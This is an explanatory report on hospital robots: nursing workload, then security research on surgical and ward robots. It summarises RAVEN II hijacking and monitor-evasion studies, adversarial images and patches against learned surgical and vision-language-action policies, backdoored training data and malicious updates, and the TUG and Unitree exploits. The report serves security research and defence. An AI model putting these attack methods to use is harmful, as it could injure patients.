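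Ward rounds were the largest item, at 0.53 hours, followed by psychological and social support. Without ward rounds, the replaceable share falls to about 39%. A robot that travels from bed to bed may save a nurse some walking, but it does not replace the nurse's judgement about each patient. The 62% figure is therefore an upper limit on what designers have attempted, not a forecast of savings.

Newer trials may not settle the matter. Veeva's *ai assisted smart interactive healthcare robot*, a trial listing, describes a study of 160 nurses, patients and caregivers that is limited to tasks that do not involve patient safety. It has no comparison group, so even a good result could reflect other changes on the ward. Reinoud Bokkers, a radiologist whose Dutch hospital uses robots to move goods, mop floors and distribute medicines, said in IO+'s *Can robots help hospitals treat ten times more patients?*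 (2026), "We have no real proof that it works."

### The work robots add

Loading a robot can cancel out the time it saves. To send something with Florence, a nurse had to fetch the item, put it in the robot's compartment and start the delivery from a dashboard. Nurses in the Singapore study said it was simpler to take the item to the patient themselves.

Readings could be slow too. The sensor did not fit properly for 60% of patients, because they placed a finger badly or struggled to lean far enough forward. Half had to give their pain score at least twice before Florence recorded it correctly. A nurse who stepped in front of the robot to test it said it braked suddenly and tipped a little.

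A trial in Finland shows how much work a more complicated robot can create. Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, observed nurses learning to control a humanoid robot through a virtual-reality headset. Välkky was an assistant robot with little independence. When the network signal dropped, it slowed or stopped and the trainers had to restart it. The researchers accompanying it held doors open and moved rugs out of its way, and it had to wear protective clothing on the ward. Managers had expected training to take hours, but it took weeks or longer, and one nurse described having to find extra time for it because the rest of the job still had to be done.

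This extra work may affect patients. *Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a review of ways to keep hospital staff, describes a survey in which nurses who spent more effort keeping robots running also reported more time pressure and more missed care. The link with time pressure was weak, and a survey cannot show which caused the other. Busy wards might simply have more trouble with their robots.

### Care that a task list leaves out

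Critics of ward robots argue that nursing is more than a series of tasks. A nurse who brings a cup of tea can see whether the patient's hand is shaking, and the patient has a chance to mention a pain that seemed too minor for the call button. If a robot brings the tea, the nurse loses that chance to observe and talk with the patient.

Nettleton and colleagues point out that work managers call menial, such as taking blood pressure or making a bed, can carry emotional meaning, so dividing nursing into skilled human care and simple mechanical chores misdescribes both. Tulk Jesso and colleagues give an example from research on preventing bathroom falls. Nurses valued the contact involved in helping patients to the toilet and wanted to improve the task, though designers might assume they would gladly hand it over.

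The argument does not show that every task needs a person at the bedside. Nettleton and colleagues reject the assumption that human contact is always better. A nurse in their study thought some patients might prefer a robot to change a catheter because the procedure is so intimate. A patient in his eighties said being fed by Välkky would be repulsive, but he was less sure once he considered that he could talk to the nurse controlling it.

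Supporters of ward robots reply that nurses already have too little time for observation and conversation, and there is good evidence for this. *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity* cites a meta-analysis in which 80% of nurses had missed at least one care activity in their latest shift. In *Care Perceptions in two ICU Nursing Care Delivery Models*, overloaded intensive-care nurses said they protected urgent treatment and cut back on comfort, emotional support and watching over patients. The fair comparison is therefore between a robot and a hurried nurse, who may bring a patient tea without staying to talk or observe.

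It is less certain that time saved by a robot would go to patients. The most direct evidence concerns dispensing cabinets, which do not move. For *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, researchers observed staff in two units of a Finnish hospital for five days each before the cabinets arrived and again afterwards. In the operating rooms, time spent preparing medicines fell by an average of 32 minutes per eight-hour shift, and direct patient care increased. But the two observation periods were two years apart. Many patients in operating rooms are also unconscious, so the extra care did not necessarily involve conversation.

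Hospitals can also free nurses' time by employing more people. In an Australian project described in *Bedside Medication Management*, pharmacy technicians took over supplying medicines on two wards. Each 20-bed ward gained almost 30 hours of nursing time a week for about 22 hours of technicians' work. Missed doses fell by 44% and delayed doses by 75%. The project suggests taking supply work away from nurses helps, but a delivery robot would have to do better than a technician to justify its cost. Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in January 2026, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that uses the Moxi robot, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*.

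Managers decide how nurses use the time that robots save. If they respond to a delivery robot by giving each nurse more patients, the nurse may have no more time for any of them. The argument that robots free nurses to spend time with patients is strongest when a robot takes over errands away from the bedside, such as walking to the pharmacy, because no contact with patients is lost. It is weaker when a robot takes readings or delivers medicines, because this removes a nurse's visit and the hospital has to trust that the nurse will make another. Nurses who seldom took readings by hand could also lose practice.

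### What nurses and patients say

Patients in the Singapore study liked Florence, but only 50% of the 53 who completed the survey trusted it to work without nurses stepping in. In the same survey, 87% considered it safe and 83% were confident that it could do its tasks well. The study excluded people with physical or cognitive impairments, who might have found the robot harder to use.

Nurses are most enthusiastic about help with heavy work and errands. In *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, nurses hoped robots would lift patients, prevent back injuries and fetch water quickly. One nurse thought patients would be happier to get water at once, although fetching it is one of the small acts that critics want to protect.

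Nurses commonly worry about empathy. Twelve of the 16 interviewed for *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?* raised concerns about interaction and emotion, including that a robot would follow fixed steps when a patient needed something different. Experience with a working robot does not always persuade nurses that it is useful. Tulk Jesso and colleagues found that nurses' comments on Reddit tended to be neutral about TUG's usefulness and very negative about Moxi's, although people who post about a robot online may not be typical of those who work with it.

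## Attacks on robots that a clinician controls remotely

Like the nurses who controlled the humanoid Välkky, surgeons who operate from a console depend on a working link to the robot, but surgeons may lose it while an instrument is inside a patient. An attacker could cut the link, change what the robot does or change what the surgeon sees.

The best-known experiments on such attacks used the RAVEN II, a two-armed surgical robot that universities use for research. The FDA has not approved it for clinical use.

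### From the surgeon's hand to the instrument and back

*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how signals travel through the RAVEN II. The surgeon moves the controls at a console and holds down a foot pedal. The console converts the hand movements into small changes of position and sends these and the state of the pedal over a network to a control computer. The computer calculates which joint angles would put each instrument in the requested place and how hard each motor must turn to get there. It checks these motor commands against fixed limits before passing them on.

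The robot also sends information back. Sensors send the positions of the motors to the computer, which uses them to correct errors a thousand times a second. A camera sends video to the console, where the surgeon watches it to choose the next movement. If the surgeon lifts their foot from the pedal, the robot's brakes engage.

An attacker could interfere at any point in this loop, but the surgeon would not see the same thing each time.

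| Link | What an attacker could change | What the surgeon would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Console | Commands before they leave the surgeon's side | Instruments that do not follow the hands |
| Network to the robot | The timing, order, content or source of commands | Late or jerky movement, or a robot that ignores the surgeon |
| Control computer | Commands after the robot has received or checked them | A sudden jump or an unexplained stop |
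| Motors and position sensors | The readings that the computer uses to correct movement | An instrument that drifts or jumps, even if the position data look normal |
| Network to the surgeon | The video, or the sense of touch if the robot provides one | A believable scene that is late or false |

### Interfering with the network: the 2015 study

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) studied attacks by someone on the network between the console and the robot. They expected remote surgery to be used on battlefields and in disaster areas, where the last part of the connection would be wireless, and they thought that part was the most likely target.

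"To Make a Robot Secure" sorts attacks by their effect on the surgeon. In intention modification, the attacker changes the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot. In intention manipulation, the attacker leaves the commands alone and changes the feedback, so a surgeon who responds sensibly to the screen may injure the patient. In hijacking, the robot ignores the surgeon and follows the attacker.

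In the experiments, twenty engineering and computer science students did a simplified version of a standard surgical training exercise. They used the robot's graspers to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard while the researchers interfered with the connection.

Delay slowed the operators down badly. The paper lists times for three people, who finished in 33 to 65 seconds with no added delay. They took two to three times as long when each command and each feedback message was delayed by about 100 milliseconds, and roughly four to twelve minutes when the delay varied between 300 and 700 milliseconds.

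It is less clear which kind of delay was worst. Bonaci and colleagues thought it was one that varied between 100 and 250 milliseconds, and most of the ten people who rated the tasks agreed. But one of the three people with published times finished in 87 seconds under that condition, and the average time was slower with the longer delays. The ratings differed significantly between delay and no delay, but not between kinds of delay.

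Lost commands disrupted the robot less. It still worked when a little over half of them were lost, although people struggled to grasp the blocks. It became almost unusable when nine in ten were lost.

Altered commands had more obvious effects, especially when they opened or closed the graspers. Four of the five people who rated this attack appear to have noticed it. All five finished the task, and they adjusted within about a second and a half even when the researchers inverted the movements of both arms. Random combinations of changes were harder to handle and led people to drop blocks or trigger the emergency stop. Small changes to the arms' position were the least noticeable. The participants knew that an attack might come, though not when, so a surgeon without that warning might take longer to realise what was happening.

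An attacker needed only to listen to the traffic and send messages to hijack the robot, which then followed the attacker's commands and discarded the surgeon's. The attacker could also trigger the emergency stop with a single false command for an unsafe movement, and keep the robot from restarting by repeating such commands. This made the stop, which is meant to protect the patient, an easy way to end the procedure.

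Bonaci and colleagues expected false video to be difficult to produce, because the robot sends back so much data, and difficult to detect. They report no experiment that tested either prediction.

### Altering commands after the safety check: the 2016 study

The 2015 study excluded attacks on the console and the robot itself, on the grounds that hospitals would closely monitor physical access to them. Alemzadeh and colleagues argued that an attacker could reach these machines remotely by entering the hospital's network, for example with a stolen password or through an unpatched device. Their experiments therefore began with malicious software already running on the robot's control computer.

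In their attack on the robot, this software altered the motor commands after the safety check, so the motors received commands that had not been checked. The arms could jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, too fast for any surgeon to react, or the robot could halt mid-task. Either could look like an ordinary malfunction.

Many altered commands did no harm, because the control loop corrected small, brief errors before they moved the instrument. The safety check, however, only compared each command with a fixed limit and did not calculate where the command would send the instrument.

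To make that calculation, the team built an integrity monitor, software that compares a robot's data with what physics or past behaviour predicts. Theirs used a mathematical model of the three joints that do most to position the instrument, which could predict the result of a command in about 0.01 milliseconds, well within the robot's one-millisecond cycle. On surgeons' advice, the team aimed to catch any jump of more than 1 mm within one or two milliseconds. The monitor raised an alarm only if the motor speed, motor acceleration and joint speed all looked abnormal.

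The team compared the monitor with the RAVEN II's existing checks in two kinds of attack. One altered the surgeon's inputs after the control software had received them, and the other altered the motor commands.

| What the attack altered | Detector | Dangerous cases caught | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | New monitor | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| Surgeon's inputs | Existing checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
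| Motor commands | New monitor | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| Motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

The monitor caught many more dangerous cases and could do so before the arm moved. But it raised more false alarms, so its overall accuracy was only slightly better. A false alarm in about one of every eight harmless cases would be a serious problem in surgery. Attacks are rare, so almost every alarm would be false, and each one might stop the robot.

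These figures come from about 3,300 runs, mostly simulated, with some repeated on the real robot. The team set the alarm limits using only two patterns of movement, far fewer than a surgeon would make in a real operation.

The monitor also needs protection. If it ran on the infected computer, the malicious software might alter commands after the monitor had approved them. Alemzadeh and colleagues recommended putting the monitor in hardware next to the motors, but warned that the small processor on the RAVEN II's interface board might not be powerful enough for the calculations.

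### What is known about commercial robots

Neither study attacked a commercial robot, and both are about a decade old, so they do not show that the da Vinci or any other current product has the same flaws. The RAVEN II accepted valid commands from any source. Bonaci and colleagues said this was almost certainly an oversight and easy to fix.

The 2016 findings on the RAVEN II may apply to other robots. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed public documents on commercial and research robots, including the da Vinci, and considered the RAVEN II's control and safety mechanisms typical. Other robots could therefore have a similar gap between checking a command and carrying it out. Outsiders would need access to a robot's software and hardware to find out whether it does.

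There is little direct evidence from hospitals. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite research at Essentia Health, an American healthcare provider, which found that a routine security scan could crash the firewalls protecting surgical robots and allow unauthorised access. The weakness was in the equipment around the robots, and the finding does not show that anyone could have controlled the robots' arms.

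### What encryption can and cannot prevent

Encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading messages. Authentication lets the robot confirm that a command came from the surgeon's console and that nobody changed it on the way. With both in place, an attacker on the network could no longer forge or rewrite commands the way researchers did in the 2015 experiments.

Encryption takes little computing power or memory. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the traffic with a standard method, processor use did not noticeably increase, and the system needed only about 3 MB of extra memory. They also pointed out that remote surgery has staff at both ends, who can agree on a secret key by phone instead of sending it over the robot's connection.

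Video was harder to secure in 2015 because of the amount of data. The team doubted that a robot could encrypt the whole feed without slowing it, so they proposed authenticating every message as a minimum. That doubt is less convincing now that ordinary video calls use encryption.

Even when messages are encrypted, an attacker can stop them from arriving by jamming a wireless link or flooding a network, and the surgeon may be unable to tell the attack from ordinary congestion. Bonaci and colleagues suggested software that monitors the connection for signs of interference, such as a second stream of commands.

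Encryption does not protect a robot if its control computer is infected. That computer has to decrypt commands before acting on them, and the 2016 attack changed commands after they were decrypted. Malicious software in the console could also change commands before they are encrypted, and the robot would accept them as genuine.

### How distance adds delay

Distance limits remote surgery even without an attacker, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, which sets a minimum delay for any route.

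In June 2025 Vipul Patel, a surgeon in Florida, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola. The American College of Surgeons reports that the signals travelled along 10,000 miles (16,000 km) of fibre and that Patel noticed no delay. The round trip over that distance takes at least 160 milliseconds, and the camera, computers and robot add to this. The students in the 2015 study slowed down with delays not much longer than this, but their delays were irregular and they were beginners, whereas Patel has performed more than 21,000 robotic prostate removals.

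Faster equipment can reduce the rest of the delay but not the travel time, so shorter routes are easier. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away* reports a delay of 0.06 seconds for an operation between London and Gibraltar, about 1,500 miles apart.

When the surgeon's console is in the same room as the robot, distance adds negligible delay and the signals need not leave the building. An attacker would need access to the room, the hospital's network or the robot's software. If the robot behaves strangely, the surgeon can look directly at the patient and walk over to the table.

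A surgeon on another continent cannot take over by hand, as one at a console in the same room could. Distance also gives an attacker more places to interfere, because the signals pass through cables and switches that neither hospital controls. But the attack in the 2016 study would work at any distance, because it happens inside the robot's own computer.

### Remote surgery in 2026

Medical device companies are preparing for remote surgery to become an option for many more patients, according to *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026). Stroke treatment is one obvious use, because patients need it quickly and may live far from a specialist.

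In March 2026 the robotics company XCath announced that a neurosurgeon had used a robot to remove a clot from a stroke patient in Panama City while working more than 200 km away. XCath reported no perceptible delay. Endovascular Today (2026) reported that a local neurosurgeon and a robot technologist were with the patient, and that no country had yet cleared the robot for sale. BioWorld's *Robotic surgery* (2026) reported that by September XCath had a breakthrough designation, an FDA status that can speed up a device's review but is not an approval.

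India, Indonesia and the Philippines have gone further and authorised the SSi Mantra robot for remote surgery. MedTech Dive reports more than 150 remote operations with it. Arab 48's *جِراحات الروبوت عن بعد... أمل تحاصره المخاطر* (2026) reports more than 173 with the robot that Sudhir Srivastava used to operate from Guyana on a patient in India. Srivastava founded the company that makes the SSi Mantra, so both figures probably describe the same robot. Neither figure shows how often the connection failed or a local surgeon had to take over.

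On 25 October 2026 Patel used the Toumai robot, made by the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot, to operate on a 66-year-old man with prostate cancer who was in another Florida hospital 35 miles away. A second surgeon stayed with the patient. EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026) reports that the hospital group, AdventHealth, found no earlier account of robotic telesurgery between two American sites. The study follows ten operations between Florida and Angola. It is measuring patient outcomes, network performance, cybersecurity and how well the alarms and backup procedures work.

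Researchers have also tried remote surgery with robots not designed for it. In July 2026 a team from the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that surgeons had used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. In one operation a humanoid worked with a human assistant, and in another two humanoids worked together. Surgeons controlled both of those robots remotely, although New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* says the pair finished the operation "solo".

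The team hopes humanoids, which cost less and take up less space than conventional surgical robots, could bring surgery to small clinics. But the operations took longer than usual, the robots needed recalibration partway through, and delay remained a problem.

A general-purpose robot may also have security flaws unrelated to surgery. New Atlas says the humanoid appears to be a modified G1 from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that Unitree robots have had credential weaknesses affecting whole fleets, and that some stayed connected to the company's servers, possibly without the operator's knowledge. The survey covers four-legged models, so it does not show that the surgical humanoid had either flaw. A hospital would still need to check for both before using such a robot on patients.

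### What holds back remote surgery in the United States

The main obstacle in the United States is regulatory approval. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported in October that the FDA had not approved any device for long-distance surgery. A year later, the Florida operation still needed an exemption that allows doctors to use an unapproved device for research. AdventHealth cautioned that one case cannot show how the system performs generally.

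Approval also depends on evidence about rare events. If the connection failed in one operation out of a hundred, a study of eleven patients would probably include no failures. Researchers therefore need many more cases, or deliberate tests of the backup procedures, to learn whether a local team can take over in time.

Responsibility for the network is another difficulty. A surgeon interviewed by Urology Times (2024) said it was hard to get medical societies and telecom regulators to agree because "nobody owns it". The systems can also be expensive. Arab 48 reports that some cost nearly $1 million, plus more than $100,000 a year for maintenance. England's health service faces similar costs, but the UK government plans to develop telesurgery networks from 2029, according to Mondaq's *The Rise Of Robot Assisted Surgery*.

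### Does human control make a robot more secure?

A common argument for keeping a clinician in control is that a person can notice an attack and stop it. The 2015 study offers some support, since most participants noticed the altered commands and quickly adapted to them. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a robot works alone, no surgeon is there to catch what its monitor misses.

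But a remote surgeon sees the patient through the robot's video and controls the robot by sending commands, and both travel over the network under attack. If the video is false, the surgeon's skill may not help, because the surgeon will be responding to the wrong scene. If an attacker has hijacked the robot, the surgeon may see the problem but be unable to stop it. Even lifting a foot from the RAVEN II's pedal sends a message over the same network, so a robot that discards the surgeon's messages would discard that one too.

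A robot that carried out a short step by itself would not need the remote surgeon's commands during that step, so an attacker on the network would have less opportunity to interfere. Remote control can make a robot less secure in this respect, even though a person is in charge. The comparison also depends on how well the robot protects its sensors and software, which it needs whether it works by itself or under remote control.

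Human control gives the most security when the clinician can see the patient and stop the robot without using the network. The surgeon at the bedside in Florida could see the patient, and a physical emergency button like the RAVEN II's works without the network. Both depend on someone being next to the patient, which is a problem for remote surgery because the places that need it most have no surgeon who could take over.

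## Attacks on robots that act on their own readings

A robot that carries out a procedure by itself needs no stream of commands from a surgeon, so an attacker cannot hijack one. But an attacker could still interfere with the readings, software or instructions the robot relies on.

### From a sensor reading to a movement

In a blood-draw robot, these parts depend on each other. The ultrasound probe takes readings, software identifies veins and other tissue in them, and planning software chooses a vein. A controller turns the plan into motor commands that move the needle. This movement changes the next reading, and the loop repeats.

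An error early in the loop can injure the patient even if every later step works perfectly. If the software estimates that a vein is 2 mm deeper than it is, an accurate controller will push the needle 2 mm too far. *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) warns of the same problem in robots that help older and disabled people, where errors in perception can lead to unsafe movements.

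Elsayed also distinguishes attackers by their access. Someone near the robot can alter what it sees or hears, while someone on the network can intercept or change its data. Others may get in through another connected device they already control. A nearby attacker can usually affect only the robots within reach, but anyone who gets into software that many robots share could affect all of them.

The table gives a hypothetical clinical example for each kind of attack.

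| What the attacker changes | Access needed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | A position near the robot, or access to its internal data | A lifting robot measures too little force and grips a patient's arm too hard |
| Camera images | An object in the camera's view, or access to the video | A suturing robot puts the needle in the wrong place |
| Training data | The recordings, or a supplier that handles them | A surgical robot works normally until a rare situation triggers a harmful movement |
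| Software updates | The manufacturer's update system | Every blood-draw robot of one model misjudges the depth of veins |
| Spoken or written instructions | A position within range of the microphone, or access to the ordering system | A delivery robot takes a medicine to the wrong ward |

### False readings from touch sensors

Robots that hold objects or support patients often use touch sensors to control their grip. These sensors convert pressure into small electrical signals, and their wiring can pick up radio waves.

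In *GhostTac*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directed radio interference at 15 touch sensors from eight manufacturers. They produced false readings in all 15 and could stop 13 from working. Sensors normally filter out rapid electrical noise, but the amplifiers in these sensors turned some of the interference into a steady signal that looked like pressure.

The team then tested a robot hand that adjusted its grip to keep the measured force within a set range. When interference lowered the reading, the hand squeezed harder and deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. When interference raised the reading, the hand loosened its grip and dropped glass bottles and an intravenous infusion device. Both attacks worked in all ten trials. The researchers could also keep the robot from detecting a real slip, or make it respond to a slip that had not happened.

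Distance limited the attack. With a large antenna, the researchers made the hand squeeze a bottle from 3 metres away, and the attack also worked through a window, a wooden door and a wall. When they varied the distance, they could shut down a sensor only from 40 cm or less. An attacker would need specialist equipment and an identical sensor to practise on, and the attack would be weaker if the robot moved quickly. The researchers tested general-purpose parts, so a medical robot with better shielding might resist the interference.

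Other kinds of touch sensor have similar weaknesses. In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) used interference to increase the force measured by a magnetic fingertip sensor more than ninefold. *PhantomTac* (2026) demonstrates an attack on a robot arm and a humanoid, using small tags that disturb their magnetic touch sensors. It suggests checking touch readings against the positions and movements of the robot's joints. For example, a reading that indicates a firm grip must be wrong if the fingers are still wide open.

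Cameras could provide another check, but Wang and colleagues point out that some tasks depend mainly on touch. A hand supporting a patient's back, for example, may hide the point of contact from the camera.

### Misleading images in robotic surgery

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (June 2026), Jin, Chen and colleagues report what they call the first study of such attacks on surgical robots that learn from demonstrations. They trained three kinds of control program on recordings of an experienced operator performing two tasks with a research version of the da Vinci. One task was to pick up foam fragments from a flesh-like model, imitating the removal of dead tissue from a wound. The other was to insert a needle into a model wound.

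The researchers then altered the video before it reached the programs. Some changes were almost invisible, and others looked like a change in lighting. The table shows the results of attacks meant to disrupt the task, combined across the three programs, with ten trials of each.

| Change to the video | Fragment removal succeeded | Needle insertion succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
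| Random noise | 23 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| One pattern, prepared in advance | 11 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| A new pattern calculated for each image | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| A change resembling different lighting | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Random noise in the images had little effect, but the programs failed when someone designed the change to exploit how they worked. Across all the attacks, including attempts to steer the robot, the programs' average success rate fell from about 72% to 11%.

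Steering the robot in a chosen direction was much harder than making it fail. The strongest steering attack changed the targeted joint's movement by up to 4.6% on average at each step of fragment removal, and by less than 1% during needle insertion. Small changes can add up over many steps, but these results do not show that an attacker could cause a specific injury.

The attacker in this experiment also had unusually good access. They knew the program's internal settings, could see the current image and alter the video as it crossed a network. The video had to cross a network because Jin and colleagues assumed that a surgeon would supervise the robot remotely. A robot that processed images on its own computer would give an outsider fewer chances to change them.

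Keeping the program secret would offer only limited protection. Many developers publish their programs' settings, and some attacks designed for one program also disrupted another trained on the same task. These attacks worked less well when the task changed.

Compressing the images was only a partial defence. It restored much of the performance lost to the prepared pattern but did nothing against the changes that resembled lighting. Another defence, training one program on attacked images, reduced its success rate at removing fragments from 90% to 30% even when nobody was attacking it, so a hospital using it would be accepting frequent failures to protect against a rare event.

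### Misleading objects in the camera's view

An attacker who cannot access the video might instead put a misleading object in front of the camera. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested this on robots that choose their movements from camera images and a written instruction. A specially designed image reduced a robot's success rate at putting a bottle in a pot from 72% to 12%, and at moving a toy between bowls from 58% to 8%. Each figure comes from 50 trials. The attacker needed partial access to the program and information about the start of the robot's movement.

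Printed images can also redirect a robot. In one demonstration in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a robot arm moved to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there while the image was in view. When the researchers removed the image, the arm went back to putting bread in a basket. When the attackers had no access to the robot's program, the robot failed in 79% to 86% of tests. But it also failed in 23.5% of tests with no image and in 39.5% with a harmless one, so the attack did not cause every failure.

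A second camera only partly protects a robot against misleading objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that such an object reduced task success by 14.3% to 18.6% even when it was visible to only one camera.

These robots handled household objects. A visitor could more easily leave a printed image on a ward than place one in front of a surgical camera inside a patient's abdomen, so this kind of attack is a greater concern for robots that fetch, lift or deliver. The altered video in Jin and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to surgery.

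### Corrupted training data and malicious updates

An attacker could also change a robot's behaviour before it reaches a patient. *SoK*, a review of humanoid robot security (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), describes an experiment in which researchers hid a trigger in the program controlling an industrial arm. The arm worked normally until an everyday object appeared, then made the movements the researchers had chosen.

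A surgical robot that learns from recordings of surgeons, like the one that removed rabbits' appendixes, could have the same weakness. If someone altered a few of the recordings, the robot might learn a harmful response to one rare situation. Ordinary tests could miss the problem because the robot would perform well whenever that situation didn't arise.

Training a program jointly across hospitals could give an attacker another way to tamper with it. Each hospital can keep its patient records and send only the changes it makes to the program. Surve and colleagues cite research in which one malicious participant replaced a joint program with a version containing a hidden function, without reducing its normal accuracy. One defence divides the demonstrations into groups during training and limits how much any group can influence the result.

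Software updates could spread harm faster. A malicious update might change the maximum needle depth on every robot of one model, and the change would remain after the robots disconnected from the network. Manufacturers can protect updates with digital signatures, which let a robot check where the software came from, but a signature does not help if an attacker steals the signing key or adds harmful code before the manufacturer signs the update. Hospitals also need updates to fix known flaws, so refusing them all would not solve the problem.

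### Hostile instructions

Robots that respond to speech may also respond to sounds that people cannot hear or recognise. Surve and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers activated voice assistants with ultrasound or hid commands in music. If a ward robot accepted spoken orders from anyone, a hidden command might send it away during a delivery.

Written instructions carry a similar risk. The gallbladder robot SRT-H followed written steps from another part of its software. If an attacker could alter those instructions in a system like this, the robot might cut a duct before clipping it, even if it made the cut accurately.

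Hospitals can limit the damage from an attack by restricting what a robot will do in response to an instruction. A delivery robot might accept a spoken request to move aside but require a nurse's badge before it opens a medicine drawer. Surve and colleagues found many documented attacks on the ways people communicate with robots, but few well-tested defences.

### The TUG flaws of 2022

The best-documented security case involving hospital robots concerns the TUG, the delivery cart described earlier. In April 2022, Cynerio (2022), which sells security products to hospitals, announced five flaws in the server that controlled these robots.

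According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), a researcher working at a customer's hospital noticed unusual network traffic from a lift and traced it to the TUG server. The server exchanged messages with the robots, the lifts and the staff's computers, but did not properly check who was sending it commands.

As a result, anyone who could reach the server over the network could take control of the robots without logging in. An attacker could drive a robot, cancel its tasks, open its medicine drawers or take pictures with its camera. Cynerio also warned that an attacker could interfere with lifts and doors, but its researchers did not try most of the harmful actions they described.

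Cynerio had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed in its advisory *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* that an attacker could gain full control of the robots' functions. The agency gave the worst flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Hundreds of hospitals used TUG robots, and the flaws affected every version of the server software before version 24. The hospital where Cynerio found the flaws had not connected its TUG system to the internet, so an attacker would have needed to get into the hospital's network first. But Cynerio found several other hospitals whose systems were open to the internet, and its researchers were able to control those robots from their own laboratory.

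Aethon, the manufacturer, fixed the flaws before Cynerio announced them. Some robots needed a new operating system and new firmware, the basic software that runs the machine. Aethon also changed hospital firewalls to block outside access while it installed the updates. CISA reported that the company had checked every site, and the agency knew of no public tools for attacking these flaws.

The case is no longer current, but it shows the limits of a robot's independence. A TUG could find its own way around a hospital, but it took its jobs from a central server, so an attacker who controlled the server did not have to deceive the robot's sensors.

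### Humanoid robots and fleet-wide compromise

Humanoid robots combine most of these weaknesses. They use many sensors, learned programs, voice controls and network connections, and work where strangers can approach them. Surve and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and identified 35 defences and 39 kinds of attack, which range from tampering with hardware to manipulating the people who talk to the robot. In one experiment they cite, the humanoid Pepper persuaded all the participants to insert unknown USB devices.

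The review is more useful as a list of possible weaknesses than as evidence of how often humanoids fail. Researchers had demonstrated many of the attacks it describes on cars, drones, industrial arms or voice assistants, and Surve and colleagues infer that similar parts in a humanoid would have similar weaknesses.

Surve and colleagues also scored three humanoid robots on how well their defences covered the listed threats. Digit scored 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%. The scores are based on public documents and the reviewers' judgements, not on security tests of the robots. They are also calculated as if each defence worked independently, although one stolen password might defeat several at once. Surve and colleagues caution against using the scores to rank robots with different capabilities.

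According to the review, no major public attack on a humanoid was known when it was written. An exploit, or working method of attack, was published in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that gave an attacker complete control of several Unitree models, including the G1, over a short-range wireless connection. The article calls this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. It does not describe any harm to patients.

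A compromised Unitree robot could find and take over others within wireless range without further action by the attacker. The flaw that allowed this was still present on 20 September 2025. This matters to hospitals because surgeons appear to have used a modified Unitree G1 in the recent operations on live pigs.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), two of whom helped discover the flaw, examined the G1 in more detail in *Cybersecurity AI*. They found the same built-in encryption keys in every unit, so someone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them against the rest. The robot also sent data about its sensors and condition to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. Even so, they considered its overall security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

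Security varies between manufacturers. Sabouri reports that experts widely treat Boston Dynamics' Spot, a four-legged robot, as a security benchmark. He also warns against assuming that data sent to a manufacturer is surveillance before checking what it contains and where it goes.

### Is a robot more secure without a remote operator?

These cases bear on the common arguments that autonomy makes a robot more secure because it no longer needs a remote operator, or less secure because nobody is there to notice an attack.

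| | Autonomy is more secure | Autonomy is less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Remote control needs a link that carries commands during the procedure | An independent robot has no clinician watching each action |
| What an attacker can do | Change or block the commands on that link | Change the robot's readings, software or instructions while it keeps working |
| What autonomy changes | The robot no longer needs the link | Nobody can notice the wrong action and stop it |
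| Conclusion | Attackers have fewer ways in | Each attack harms more patients before anyone discovers it |

A robot that takes no commands from a surgeon avoids the kind of command tampering that worked on the RAVEN II, so the argument that autonomy is more secure starts from a true premise.

The weakness in this argument is that robots without an operator usually still have a remote link, so that manufacturers can update them and hospitals can manage the fleet. The TUG received its commands through such a link, and the G1 sent its data through one. Removing the surgeon's link therefore removes only one of the routes an attacker could use.

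A hospital could still benefit from disconnecting the robot from the network during each procedure and installing updates only between patients. An attacker could not then send the robot new commands while a needle was in someone's arm. But this would not protect against a harmful update the hospital had already installed.

Good evidence also supports the first steps of the argument that autonomy is less secure. In the touch-sensor experiments, the hand kept adjusting its grip in response to false readings instead of stopping. The altered video also made the robot move wrongly without first shutting it down.

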